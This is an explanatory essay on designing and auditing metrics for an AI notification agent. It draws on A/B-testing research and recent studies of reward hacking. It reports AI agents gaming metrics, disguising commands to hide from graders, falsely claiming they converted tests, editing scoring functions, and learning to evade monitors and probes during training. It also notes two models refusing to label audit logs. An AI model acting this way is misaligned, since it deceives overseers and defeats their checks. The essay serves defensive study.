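An agent can easily split one visit into two, because companies commonly treat a session as over after 30 minutes without activity. For example, it can announce that a parcel has left the depot and wait 40 minutes before giving the delivery time. An agent can hide the switch that turns off notifications only if it controls the settings page, but without that control it could still send most of its notifications to people who never change their settings. Survey results look better if the app asks its question just after a message from a friend, and people who have deleted the app never see the question.

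Incremental visits are the best of the seven metrics for most purposes, because the agent gets no credit for visits people would have made anyway. However, this metric also counts visits that people regret.

### How a fault raised Bing's metrics

A bug in an experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, once gave users very poor results. Kohavi and colleagues report that queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more adverts because the adverts looked relevant by comparison. Bing's executives had set its share of all queries and its revenue per search as long-term goals, so a team that judged experiments by the same measures would have counted the bug as an improvement.

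To find a better measure, the researchers split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

The number of users can't help in an A/B test, because the engineers decide how many users get each version. Queries per session is ambiguous, since more queries may mean that people are struggling, and fewer may mean that they have given up. That leaves sessions per user, which should rise if satisfied people come back more often. Bing made it a key component of its overall evaluation criterion, the measure a company uses to decide whether a change has succeeded.

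In an invented example, the average user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, for a total of 20 queries. A bug raises this to 2.2 queries per session, so the total rises to 22. Some months later, frustrated users have cut back to 8 sessions, and the total has fallen to 17.6. If the company had measured success by sessions per user, it would have had no reason to keep the bug at the start and a strong reason to remove it later.

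Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, still recommend this measure for search engines. They advise against judging short tests by profit, which a company can increase for a while by raising prices.

A notification company can't just copy Bing, because people decide when to search, whereas a notification agent can prompt a visit at any time. If the company counted only unprompted visits, meaning those that no notification prompted, the agent could raise the count by sending nothing, since some people who would have tapped a notification would open the app themselves. For the same reason, a fall in unprompted visits could mean that people are losing interest in the app, or only that they now open it through notifications.

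### Google's tests of what users learn

Google's search advertising team had a similar problem. When Google shows more adverts, clicks rise immediately because there is more to click on, but users may gradually learn to ignore adverts. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain that the gradual effect is often much smaller than the immediate one, which varies with the season and other changes to the system. They found it basically impossible to separate the two effects by statistical modelling, so they changed the experiment's design.

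The first design adds a final period in which both groups get the same treatment. For example, after showing one group many adverts and the other few for three months, Google shows both groups the same adverts. Any remaining difference in how often they click must come from what they learned in the earlier months. The drawback is that nobody sees a result until the end.

The second design gives results during the experiment. Each day, the engineers draw a new random group from people who normally get the old version and show them the new one for that day only. They compare this group with people who have had the new version all along. Both groups see the new version that day, so the difference again reflects what the long-term group has learned.

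A company could measure the lasting effect of frequent notifications by comparing users who have received them for months with users who have just started. Suppose one group has received five notifications a day for two months, while most users get one. If that group opens 12% of its notifications on day 60, and a group getting five for the first time opens 20%, two months of heavy sending have reduced the open rate by 8 percentage points.

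Google found that users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve. If L is the eventual change and h is the time it takes to get halfway, the change after t days is

L × (1 − 2^(−t/h))

Experts report that changes to feeds take one month to reach half their eventual effect. At that rate, a two-week test would show 28% of the effect and a 90-day test 88%. Google's studies usually lasted about three months.

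*Focus on the Long-Term*, by Hohnhold and colleagues, reports that people became more or less willing to click on adverts depending on the quality of the adverts they had already seen or clicked. Quality meant the relevance of the advert and of the page it led to. The team used these results to build a criterion that predicts long-run effects from short-run measures. Google also cut the number of adverts in its mobile search results by about half over two years, although short tests might have supported showing more. Hohnhold and colleagues say the cut was good for both users and the business.

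The predictive model was based on only a few studies and did not cover interface changes, which the team found much harder to model. The method also measures only whether people keep responding. It would detect users who had learned to ignore notifications, but if notifications had trained people to check the app compulsively, the learned effect would be positive and look like a success.

### Incremental effects, longer windows and holdouts

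To count incremental visits, the company has to withhold some notifications at random. The count still leaves out notifications that are useful without causing a visit.

The result also depends on what the company withholds. Instagram's experiment dropped individual digests, so it measures the effect of one digest on a person who still gets everything else, but it can't measure the effect of the whole stream. Someone fed up with 20 notifications a day will hardly notice if 19 arrive instead.

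A holdout measures the combined effect of all the agent's notifications. The company might choose 1% of its users at random and, for a year, notify them only about messages from people they know. This would also detect harm that builds up over many small changes. If each of twenty launches loses 0.2% of the audience, each loss could be too small for a normal test to detect, but together they come to 3.9%.

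*Evaluating for the long term* mentions two drawbacks of a holdout: engineers have to maintain an older version, and some users miss out on improvements. If the company keeps changing the product, the comparison also measures the combined effect of the changes without showing which one did the damage. The paper also warns that short experiments tend to include too many very active users and may leave out anyone who doesn't visit during the test. The notification company should therefore draw its holdout from all accounts and keep counting people after they leave.

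Lengthening an ordinary test is simpler. In the worked example, going from 7 days to 28 changed the best policy from 20 notifications a day to 5. Kohavi and Longbotham recommend running a test for at least one full week and then several more, or longer if people's first reaction may not last. However, a longer test does not narrow the range of uncertainty in the percentage change in sessions per user, so the company needs more users to make that result more precise.

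Even a long measurement period can miss some of the harm if it ends when the notifications stop. Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer (2026) studied marketing experiments on nearly half a million customers and found that people responded less as companies contacted them repeatedly, and that their responsiveness recovered slowly. Tired users may also affect the results of the next experiment that includes them.

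### Using surrogates

A company can get a quicker answer by using a surrogate, a short-run measure meant to predict a long-run outcome. Suppose the company wants to know how a change will affect the number of people who still allow notifications in six months. The simplest surrogate is the change's effect on that number after two weeks, perhaps multiplied by a factor from past experiments.

*Evaluating for the long term*, a paper by industry experts, concludes that this simple approach is often hard to beat. Complicated formulas that combine many measures may predict better in theory, but decision-makers stop trusting a formula when nobody can explain why its result changed. The simple approach works poorly for rare events, such as users switching notifications off. A notification company may therefore need a second measure, such as how many notifications in a row people ignore.

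The experts prefer to use past experiments to find out how well such a measure predicts the outcome, because ordinary usage data often give biased estimates. But learning a formula from experiments alone takes at least as many long experiments as the formula has components, and many companies don't have enough.

Past experiments can also mislead, because a chance difference between the groups can affect both early and late results. One remedy is to randomly split each experiment's participants into two halves, then measure the short-run effect in one half and the long-run effect in the other. Because the halves contain different people, chance differences in one are independent of those in the other.

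The experts also think that surrogates generally work only for the kind of experiment they came from. One of them described how a surrogate could be gamed. Past experiments might show that changes that raise engagement after 7 days also raise it after 60, so a team starts sending a notification every 7 days. Engagement on day 7 goes up, but this no longer means that engagement on day 60 will too. People now return because of a reminder, while in the earlier experiments they may have returned because the product had improved.

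The paper's main advice is that nothing can replace a well-run long experiment, and that even a few are very useful for checking a surrogate. But better statistics can't make up for predicting the wrong outcome. Even if the notification company's surrogate perfectly predicted daily active users in six months, it would still be predicting engagement.

### Guardrails and weighted sums

A guardrail metric can reveal harm that the main metric doesn't measure. Kohavi and Longbotham describe a Bing experiment that added extra links to adverts. Revenue rose, but pages loaded more slowly and measures of user experience got worse, probably because the links took up space. When Bing showed fewer adverts to make room for the links, the change still brought in tens of millions of dollars a year, and users were no worse off.

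The harm can also appear far from the feature being tested. In *The ultimate guide to A/B testing* (Lenny's Podcast, 2023), Ronny Kohavi recalls a new version of the Windows search index that gave more relevant results but quickly drained laptop batteries. A notification team would probably think to measure how many users turn off notifications or delete the app, but it should also track effects such as battery use and customer service complaints.

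Companies can combine a guardrail with the main metric in two ways. They can subtract the harm from the score, which gives a weighted sum, or they can treat the guardrail as a constraint and reject any policy whose harm exceeds a set limit. The table compares the two, using invented results for 1,000 users over 28 days.

| Policy | Opens | Switch-offs | Opens − 50 × switch-offs | Opens − 100 × switch-offs | Limit of 20 switch-offs |
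|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained | 8,000 | 10 | 7,500 | 7,000 | Passes |
| Pushy | 12,000 | 60 | 9,000 | 6,000 | Fails |
| Alarming | 20,000 | 100 | 15,000 | 10,000 | Fails |

Suppose the company first compares only the restrained and pushy policies. With a weight of 50, the pushy policy wins, so the company doubles the weight and the restrained policy comes out ahead. Then the agent discovers alarming headlines. These cost even more switch-offs but bring in so many opens that they win at either weight. In general, a harmful policy beats a restrained one whenever

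extra opens > weight × extra switch-offs

A higher weight only increases the number of opens a policy needs to make up for its switch-offs. At a weight of 200, a policy with 100 switch-offs needs more than 26,000 opens to win, which is less than one open per user per day. The limit of 20 rules out such a policy however many opens it gets.

A weighted sum with the right weight would often pick the same policy as the limit, as a weight of 100 does for the first two policies. But that weight depends on the options available when someone chose it, and an optimising agent keeps finding new ones. When Prabhakar and colleagues tested different weights on visits using past data from LinkedIn, higher weights led the agent to send more notifications.

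An agent under a constraint has no reason to stay well below the limit, so it may use up the whole allowance. A strict limit also blocks a policy with 21 switch-offs, however much good it would do. Weighted sums are better for trade-offs that the company is willing to make, such as a little less revenue for a slightly faster app. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) report in *Introduction and Motivation* that Bing's criterion weighs revenue against measures of users' experience.

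Han and colleagues proposed rewarding hearts only for responses that also score well on helpfulness, so that extra hearts could no longer make up for an unhelpful reply. A goodbye should pass this test when the user is about to leave and fail when it interrupts a conversation. They left this constraint for future work, and its effectiveness would depend on how well the helpfulness model detects a badly timed goodbye.

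A constraint also fails if the test is too small to detect a breach. Suppose 1% of users normally switch notifications off during a test, and each group has 10,000 people. The margin of error on the difference between the groups is then about 0.28 percentage points. A rise from 1% to 1.2% would usually not be statistically significant, even though a fifth more people switched notifications off. A company that launches any change that shows no statistically significant harm would therefore launch this one.

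The safer rule requires evidence that the harm is below the limit. If the limit is 0.2 points, the top of the 95% confidence interval must be below 0.2. With 10,000 people in each group, a policy would fail this test even if both groups lost the same number of users. With 50,000 in each group, the margin of error shrinks to about 0.12 points, and a harmless policy has a good chance of passing.

### Asking users

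Counting how often people open notifications or switch them off misses people who put up with notifications they don't want. The most direct remedy is to take a random sample of sent notifications, opened or not, and ask the recipients whether they were glad to get them, didn't mind or would rather not have had them.

The agent must not control which users are surveyed, because it could raise its score by picking those likely to answer favourably. The survey's wording should also stay the same, because a question like "Did you enjoy this update from your friends?" invites a more favourable answer.

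Most people will probably ignore the question. If 1,000 people get it, 100 reply and 80 of those say they were glad, the satisfaction rate looks like 80%. But the true figure could be from 8%, if none of the people who didn't reply were glad, to 98%, if all of them were. Comparing two groups helps if people in both are equally likely to answer, so the company should check that the response rates match.

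Even honest survey answers can be a poor measure of whether users benefited. Users rated a flattering chatbot favourably, and they may also say they were glad to get a notification that flattered them. Each survey also interrupts them again.

### Caps and stopping rules

A hard cap on notifications limits the damage even when every metric is wrong. If each user can get at most one notification a day, the agent can still waste it or make it misleading, but it can't flood the user with them.

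O'Brien and colleagues point out that a fixed cap can also block notifications that users want. Someone following a breaking news story may want many notifications today and very few tomorrow. They argue that a policy that was optimal for the true objective would need no cap. That is correct in theory, but a company whose metric is only a proxy has good reason to keep the cap, and it can let people raise the limit for a particular topic or event.

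Meta set an overall budget for Instagram's daily digests by ranking them by estimated incremental value and sending only a fixed share from the top. This kept the volume steady when the model's estimates drifted. But an overall budget doesn't stop any one person from getting too many notifications, which requires a cap for each user.

Some companies may lose little revenue under a low cap. Groupon's *Why we cut email volume in half overnight and grew the channel* reports that in April 2025 the company cut the messages it sent new subscribers in their first weeks by more than 80%. Fewer people unsubscribed, and revenue held steady. Groupon compared subscribers from before and after a worldwide change, so something else may explain part of the result. In a separate 47-day A/B test in the UK, sending fewer messages raised gross profit per message. That metric has the same weakness as the open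 rate, because dropping the least profitable messages raises the average even if total profit falls.

A cap says how many notifications the agent may send, while a stopping rule says when it must stop, even if it has some of its allowance left. The company could use three such rules:

- After a user ignores three notifications in a row, the agent waits two weeks.
- Each event, such as a new photo album, can produce only one notification per person.
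- An open or a reply never triggers another notification by itself.

The first rule stops an agent from pestering people who have lost interest, and the other two prevent self-triggering loops. The software that sends the messages should enforce all three, because an instruction in the agent's prompt is much weaker, as the coding experiments showed when agents exploited shortcuts that their rules had described. Stopping rules don't prevent misleading notifications that people open every time.

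### Does every new metric become a new target?

Someone who accepts Goodhart's law might object that changing the metric only moves the problem, because an agent scored on survey answers instead of opens will learn to game the survey. Skalse and colleagues' theorem supports this objection, since it implies that nearly every proxy is hackable when an agent can choose any policy.

A metric that an agent could game in principle may still be much harder to game than another. An agent can raise total opens just by sending more notifications. To get more people in a random survey to say they were glad to receive a notification, it has to change what they think of its notifications, and the easiest way may be to send better ones. The company can also limit how hard the agent optimises the metric, restrict what it can do, and keep some checks that it never optimises.

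The version of Meta's chatbot with the smaller weight on hearts did not repeatedly say goodbye, but it still said "bye" more often than the baseline. Han and colleagues found that trying several weights was an effective way to limit over-optimisation. However, a company that picks the strongest setting without visible gaming may be picking one where the gaming is hard to see.

Limiting the agent's actions is more reliable, if the company can accept the restrictions. An agent that can only choose among approved messages can't invent a false security warning, and one without access to the settings page can't hide the switch. The theorem's guarantee that a hack exists also doesn't apply when the agent must choose from a small, fixed set of policies. However, the restricted agent can't discover a good message that nobody thought to approve.

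An unoptimised check is a measure that is not part of the agent's reward. LinkedIn's reward did not include the number of weekly active users, and a fall in that number helped to reveal that the policy was sending too many notifications. At Meta, researchers read conversations and counted goodbyes, and the chatbot had not learned to optimise for either check.

Kohavi and Longbotham recommend computing many measures, perhaps hundreds, but deciding by one overall criterion. If a company tests 200 measures at the usual 5% threshold, about 10 will look significant by chance even when nothing has changed. It should therefore name its most important checks before the test and repeat the experiment if a measure moves unexpectedly.

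A check can also turn into a target without anyone training on it. Suppose a survey catches a harmful version of the agent 95% of the time. If the team keeps submitting harmful versions until one passes, the chance that this happens within twenty attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The company can limit the number of attempts, survey new people each time, and keep a second check that the team sees only before a full launch. These precautions slow gaming, but the company will still have to replace its metrics from time to time.

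### A metric for the notification agent

The definition below puts these remedies together. The numbers are invented starting points, and a real company would set its own from past experiments.

| Part | Definition |
|---|---|
| Goal | Users hear promptly about things they are glad to know and are otherwise left alone |
| Formula | (glad answers − "rather not" answers) ÷ (share of notifications surveyed × users in the group), with the agent minus without it |
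| Unit | Net glad notifications per user, counting everyone assigned to the group, including people who later leave |
| Window | 28 days for each test, plus a one-year holdout of 1% of users |
| Exclusions | Messages written by other people, security alerts, reminders that users set themselves, and test accounts |
| Guardrails | Switch-offs and deletions less than 0.2 percentage points above the comparison group, at the top of the 95% confidence interval; survey response rates within 2 points of each other |
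| Cap | One notification a day and three a week for each person, with the three stopping rules |
| Owner | A named person outside the growth team, who can switch the agent off and reviews the definition every six months |

Suppose the company tests the agent on 50,000 users and gives another 50,000 only the excluded kinds of message and a simple weekly summary. The survey covers 1% of the notifications that count towards the metric. With the agent, 600 people say they were glad and 150 would rather not have had the notification, so the score is 450 ÷ (0.01 × 50,000) = 0.9. In the comparison group, the figures are 350 and 50, so the score is 0.6. The agent added 0.3 net glad notifications per user over the 28 days, with a margin of error of about 0.13. If it also passes the guardrails, the company can launch it.

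The exclusions need protection, because an agent that could label a promotion as a security alert would escape the cap. The owner should decide which messages belong in each category, and the sending software should enforce this. The owner's pay should not depend on engagement, because that would give them a reason to loosen the limits.

Surveys are too sparse to score every message, so the agent still needs a quicker signal. It could choose among approved messages by estimating how many extra visits each would cause, as Instagram does with its digests. The company would then use the survey results to decide whether to keep that version of the agent. The agent would still have some incentive to encourage compulsive visits, but it can't write its own messages and can send at most three a week.

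The formula counts people who don't answer as zero, so a message that bores everyone doesn't lower the agent's score unless it takes a slot that a better message could have used. The company could discourage such messages by subtracting a small amount from the score for each notification. A harder problem is a message that people like but don't need, such as "Your photos made three friends smile today". People may truthfully say they were glad to get it, and whether the agent should send it depends on whether the company wants to inform people or please them.

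## What to log so that gaming shows

A survey can show that fewer people are glad of their notifications, but engineers need a record of the agent's decisions to find out what it did to cause the change. The score alone won't help, because it goes up when an agent games it, as *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, points out. The guide recommends logging every attempt in full, along with each component of the reward and flags for suspicious behaviour, so that engineers can use old records to answer new questions.

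A basic notification log has one row per message, showing the user, the message and whether the user opened it. It doesn't record which notifications an open set off, so a self-triggering chain of 50 notifications looks the same as 50 unrelated ones. Every row can be accurate and the open rate can look normal. The log also omits the times when the agent sent nothing, and it doesn't distinguish automatic opens from a person's taps.

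### A record for each decision

The software should write a record every time the agent decides whether to notify a user, even if it sends nothing. The examples in this table come from an invented loop in a photo-sharing app.

| Field | Example | Reason for keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision, time and user | Decision 7, 09:03, Dee | Links the decision to later events |
| Options | Album update, event reminder, send nothing | Shows what the agent rejected, including silence |
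| Choice and its probability | Album update, 0.95 | Lets engineers estimate how another policy would have done |
| What the agent knew | Cal's account viewed the photo; Dee got an album update two minutes ago | Lets reviewers compare similar situations and check the message against the facts |
| Trigger | An open of notification 5 | Shows what made the agent run |
| Chain and round | Chain 1, round 4 | Shows how far the message is from the original event |
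| Response and responder | Opened after 0.4 seconds with the screen off, probably by software | Separates readers from programs |
| Negative responses | No dismissal, mute or switch-off | Shows annoyance that opens miss |
| Later outcomes | Still reachable after 28 days; no survey answer | Shows delayed harm |
| Versions | Agent 12, prompt 4, metric 3 | Shows whether the agent or the scoring changed |

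A company often can't be certain whether a person or a program opened a message, so it should log the evidence, such as the delay before it was opened and the state of the screen, and allow the answer "unknown". It should also distinguish "no" from "not measured". For example, Google's standard analytics code doesn't log dismissals on iPhones, so recording them as zero would make the user look more content than the data can show.

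The version of the metric matters because a new definition can change the score even when the agent's behaviour stays the same. If the company stops counting automatic opens, for example, the open rate may collapse. Without the version number, an engineer looking at the graph a year later might blame the agent.

A language-model agent can also give a reason for each choice. These reasons are worth logging, but reviewers should not assume they accurately describe what happened. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a coding agent that said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one it failed to convert. A reviewer would need a separate record of the agent's actions to see that its summary was false.

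### Keeping records out of the agent's reach

Agents sometimes try to change the evidence. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems wrongly believed that the test's scorer would check their transcripts. They disguised some of the commands they had run in about 7% of the transcripts investigators examined, as Hochberg recounts in *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026). OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its own graders and monitors read.

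Protected records also let the company check less often. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) analyse random audits as an economic problem and conclude that rare audits can deter misconduct if the evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent can't learn in advance what the auditor will check, and the penalties are large enough to make up for the rarity of audits. If the agent can erase the evidence, the company has to reduce what the agent gains from misconduct or make concealment harder.

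The software that sends the notifications, rather than the agent, should write the records and store them in a system that accepts new entries but not changes to old ones. Engineers can correct a mistake by adding an entry that refers to the wrong one. The agent can have a copy of any results it needs, but the company should calculate the score from the original events. These precautions keep the agent from adding false opens to the database. They don't address opens that did happen but were triggered by software instead of a person, so engineers need other evidence in the log to identify those.

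### A loop in the log

In this invented log, Dee adds a photo to an album she shares with Ben and Cal. Whenever someone opens a notification about the album, the app's agent chooses whether to notify the other two. Cal and Dee both have AI assistants that open every notification. To collect data on alternatives, the sending software follows the agent's choice 95% of the time and does the opposite the other 5%.

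| Decision | Time | Trigger | Round | User | Choice | Probability | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | Dee adds a photo | 1 | Ben | Send | 0.95 | Ignored |
| 2 | 09:00 | Dee adds a photo | 1 | Cal | Send | 0.95 | Opened by software |
| 3 | 09:01 | Open of 2 | 2 | Dee | Send | 0.95 | Opened by software |
| 4 | 09:01 | Open of 2 | 2 | Ben | Hold | 0.05 | – |
| 5 | 09:02 | Open of 3 | 3 | Cal | Send | 0.95 | Opened by software |
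| 6 | 09:02 | Open of 3 | 3 | Ben | Send | 0.95 | Dismissed |
| 7 | 09:03 | Open of 5 | 4 | Dee | Send | 0.95 | Opened by software |
| 8 | 09:03 | Open of 5 | 4 | Ben | Send | 0.95 | Switched notifications off |
| 9 | 09:04 | Open of 7 | 5 | Cal | Send | 0.95 | Opened by software |

Four queries on the full records lead to a different conclusion than a basic log, which would show eight notifications and five opens, an excellent open rate of 62.5%.

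| Query | Result |
|---|---|
| How long is the longest chain? | Five rounds in four minutes |
| How many notifications does each open set off? | 1.5 (six notifications from the first four opens) |
| What share of opens came from software? | All five |
| Is the score rising while a measure outside the reward falls? | Yes: opens rise every minute, while the number of reachable users falls from three to two |

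Engineers should also run the second query separately for each kind of account. In the first four rounds, the app sent seven notifications, which set off six more, an average of 0.86 each. That suggests the chain will die out. But the four sent to Cal and Dee set off four more to Cal and Dee. Their assistants open everything, so the loop can continue after Ben has gone, and would break only if the software held a message back, as it occasionally does.

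The fourth query is the most widely useful, because it can reveal gaming that nobody thought to look for. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives an extreme example. The researchers trained a small language model to replace a series of digits according to given rules, but the automatic checker checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned the reward. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited a quarter of the accepted answers in full and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% of the model's answers were correct.

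A notification company has no such exact check, but it could compare weekly opens with the answers to its random survey. A single bad week could be chance. If opens climb for a month while the survey results fall, the company has a good reason to stop the agent and read what it has been sending.

Grouping suspicious cases by trigger and message type also helps. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, an automated judge flagged 24 of 500 successful runs as reward hacking, all from 10 of the 89 tasks. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for office work, reports four confirmed cases among 4,352 runs, all from repeated attempts at one task. Clusters like these point to a loophole in the task. If most of the notification agent's long chains begin with shared albums, engineers can fix the album feature without retraining.

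### Why choices and probabilities matter

A log that covers only sent notifications can't show what would have happened without them. When Twitter's engineers modelled streaks, their data contained no record of when the system had chosen not to send, according to O'Brien and colleagues. Most of the data also came from a fixed rule that sent everything up to the daily limit, so there were no similar users from whom the system had randomly withheld a notification. The engineers therefore had to guess κ, the share of the pattern that the notifications caused.

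LinkedIn's engineers avoided this by randomising some decisions and recording the probability of each choice. With those probabilities, a company can estimate how a new policy would have performed before trying it on anyone. The method is called importance sampling, or reweighting. It uses only the records in which the old system happened to do what the new policy would have done, and counts each one as

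1 ÷ (probability of the recorded choice)

A choice that the old system made one time in ten counts ten times, to make up for the nine times the system chose something else.

In the earlier example of 1,000 regular and 1,000 occasional users, a notification raises a regular user's chance of visiting from 90% to 92% and an occasional user's from 10% to 30%. Suppose the existing system notifies regular users with probability 0.9 and occasional users with probability 0.1.

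| Users | Choice | Probability | Decisions | Visits | Reweighted visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Send | 0.9 | 900 | 828 | 828 ÷ 0.9 = 920 |
| Regular | Hold | 0.1 | 100 | 90 | 90 ÷ 0.1 = 900 |
| Occasional | Send | 0.1 | 100 | 30 | 30 ÷ 0.1 = 300 |
| Occasional | Hold | 0.9 | 900 | 90 | 90 ÷ 0.9 = 100 |

In the raw records, 858 of the 1,000 people who got a notification visited, compared with 180 of the 1,000 who did not. This gap of 68 percentage points overstates the effect of notifications, mainly because the system sent them to people who were going to visit anyway. After reweighting, sending to everyone would produce 920 + 300 = 1,220 visits from the 2,000 users, and sending to no one would produce 900 + 100 = 1,000, so notifications raise the visit rate by 11 percentage points.

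We can use the same table to evaluate policies that nobody has run. Notifying only the occasional users would produce 900 + 300 = 1,200 visits, almost as many as notifying everyone, with half the notifications.

Reweighting fails if the old system never made the choice in question, because there are no records to count. It is also unreliable if the choice was rare. The estimate of 300 visits depends on 30 people, so if nine more had visited by chance, it would have risen by 90. Long sequences of choices make reweighting even less reliable. If a system makes 20 decisions about each user by tossing a coin, only about one user in a million will have received exactly the sequence a new policy would have chosen. Yuan and colleagues reduced this problem by weighting records by how often each policy would lead to a given kind of situation, instead of matching whole sequences.

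These calculations are worth doing before a launch because a new policy is often worse than the old one. In LinkedIn's simulation, only 38 of 128 policies (about 30%) beat the existing one. Reweighting doesn't make the outcome more meaningful, though, because visits that users regret still count.

The downside of randomisation is that some users will get a message that the agent would have held back or miss one that it would have sent. The company should exempt urgent messages, such as security alerts. The sending software should make the random choice, because a language model asked to "send this 95% of the time" may not do so, and its own estimate of the probability can't replace the real one.

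### Automated review of agent logs

Queries can count rounds and opens, but they can't easily detect whether a message was misleading. Judging that requires reading the messages, and there may be far too many for people to read. After the Hugging Face incident, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had about 1,300 transcripts to investigate, many of them millions of tokens long. It spent roughly $400,000 using AI agents to analyse them, according to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026).

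Hall and Thompson tested how well language models do this kind of work, using agent logs that METR had published a year earlier and in which people had labelled misbehaviour. When METR (2025) first tested AI auditors on these logs, the best caught 80% to 90% of the misbehaviour while wrongly flagging 5% of harmless runs. At the same false-alarm rate, the best auditors in Hall and Thompson's test caught nearly all the reward hacking. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report on what appears to be the same study, puts the detection rate at about 98%.

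The practical value of these rates depends on how common gaming is, and the audits give very different figures. The four cases in *Occamy-1.0* are about 0.1% of its runs. Zhang found severe cases of agents overselling their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and of agents evading monitoring in a similar share. The judge in *K2-Horizon* flagged 4.8% of successful runs. The table shows what an auditor with a 98% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would find in 100,000 runs at each level of gaming.

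| Share of runs with gaming | Gamed runs caught | Gamed runs missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98 | 2 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 2% | 1,960 | 40 | 4,900 | 29% |
| 4.8% | 4,704 | 96 | 4,760 | 50% |

If one run in a thousand involves gaming, a reviewer would go through about 50 false alarms to find each real case. OpenTools reports a lower ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches. The rates in the table would produce that ratio if about 3.3% of runs involved gaming.

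A judge with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 25 of 500 honest runs, so the 24 flags in the *K2-Horizon* audit would prove little by themselves. The way they cluster on a few tasks is better evidence, as are the agents' own notes. One agent accidentally deleted data it was supposed to recover, then wrote "Jackpot!" when it found the solution in a public code repository.

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not for catching nearly every case. The estimate has to allow for false alarms. If the auditor flags 7% of runs, the share with gaming is

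(0.07 − 0.05) ÷ (0.98 − 0.05) = 2.2%

This correction is sensitive to small errors. If the false-alarm rate is actually 6% instead of 5%, the corrected estimate falls to 1.1%. The company should therefore have people check a random sample of its own notifications, including some that the auditor passed, instead of relying on error rates from someone else's data.

Another way to reduce false alarms is to run the queries first and audit only the runs they flag. Suppose 100 of 100,000 runs involve gaming, and the queries flag 2,000 runs, including 80 of the gamed ones. The auditor would then catch about 78 gamed runs and raise 96 false alarms, so 45% of its alarms would be real, compared with 2% if it checked every run. However, it would miss the 20 gamed runs that the queries didn't flag, and its error rate might be higher on runs that look odd for innocent reasons.

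METR's labelled logs may also make auditing look easier than it will be. METR found many of the reward-hacking cases by searching for unusual scores and words such as "cheating", so subtle cases are probably missing. In code, the cheat is often visible, as when OpenAI's o3 model edited a scoring function so that every submission passed. But a notification such as "Your account needs attention" looks harmless unless the auditor can see that nothing was wrong with the account, so the decision record should include the facts behind each message.

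AI auditors also have weaknesses of their own. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Two of the newer models that Hall and Thompson tried, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the logs, although a different prompt might have worked.

### Using a monitor's verdicts in training

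If a company penalises the agent whenever a monitor flags a misleading notification, the monitor becomes part of the reward, and the agent can learn to game it too.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* with Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. In their main experiment, the model had to solve programming problems but could also earn the reward by rewriting the function that ran its tests. They subtracted points whenever a monitor flagged an answer. One kind of monitor was a probe, a small program that checks the model's internal activity for signs of cheating, and the other was a larger language model that judged the finished answer.

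Most runs still ended in reward hacking. Models trained against the judge learned to make their hacks look legitimate. The share of hacks with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed neatly labelled test results rose from 5% to 21%. Some hacks printed "All tests passed!" The model trained against the probe first exploited the probe's existing mistakes, then changed its internal activity in ways that lowered the probe's score.

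A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked during training. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and made their mistakes at random. These did at least as well as real monitors of the same or higher accuracy, because a real monitor makes the same mistake every time it sees a certain trick, while random mistakes have no pattern for the model to learn.

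Weak or infrequent penalties failed to stop the hacking, while strong ones suppressed it but made the model more likely to learn to evade detection. Discarding flagged answers instead of penalising them stopped the model from changing its internal activity to evade the probe, but the model still found hacks that the probe missed. Discarding answers flagged by the judge brought no benefit. Even without a monitor, using easier problems reduced the share of runs ending in reward hacking from 100% to 60%.

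Training against a monitor can work if the monitor is good enough. In another experiment, the model wrote biographies and learned to invent facts because the reward favoured detail. A simple judge did nothing to prevent this, but a more capable judge with a lower flagging threshold suppressed it completely. The study covers one small model and loopholes the researchers already knew about, so a company facing an unknown loophole should expect worse results.

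Hochberg uses a simple mathematical model to explain when a penalty leads to concealment. In a notification example with invented numbers, an agent earns 1 point when a user opens a message. It loses 0.30 points for the effort of an honest message, 0.05 for a misleading one, and another 0.10 if it disguises the misleading message. The monitor catches 90% of openly misleading messages and 30% of disguised ones, and the agent gets no reward for caught messages. For simplicity, users open every misleading message, and every honest message when there is real news.

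| Action | Payoff without the penalty | Payoff with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest message on a day with real news | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Openly misleading message | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Disguised misleading message | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Sending nothing | 0 | 0 |

The penalty makes honesty the agent's best choice on days with real news, but on days without any, the agent does best by sending a disguised message, and the company sees fewer flags. For silence to be the better choice on those days, the monitor would have to catch more than 85% of disguised messages. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues more generally that penalties from an imperfect monitor can favour violations it fails to detect.

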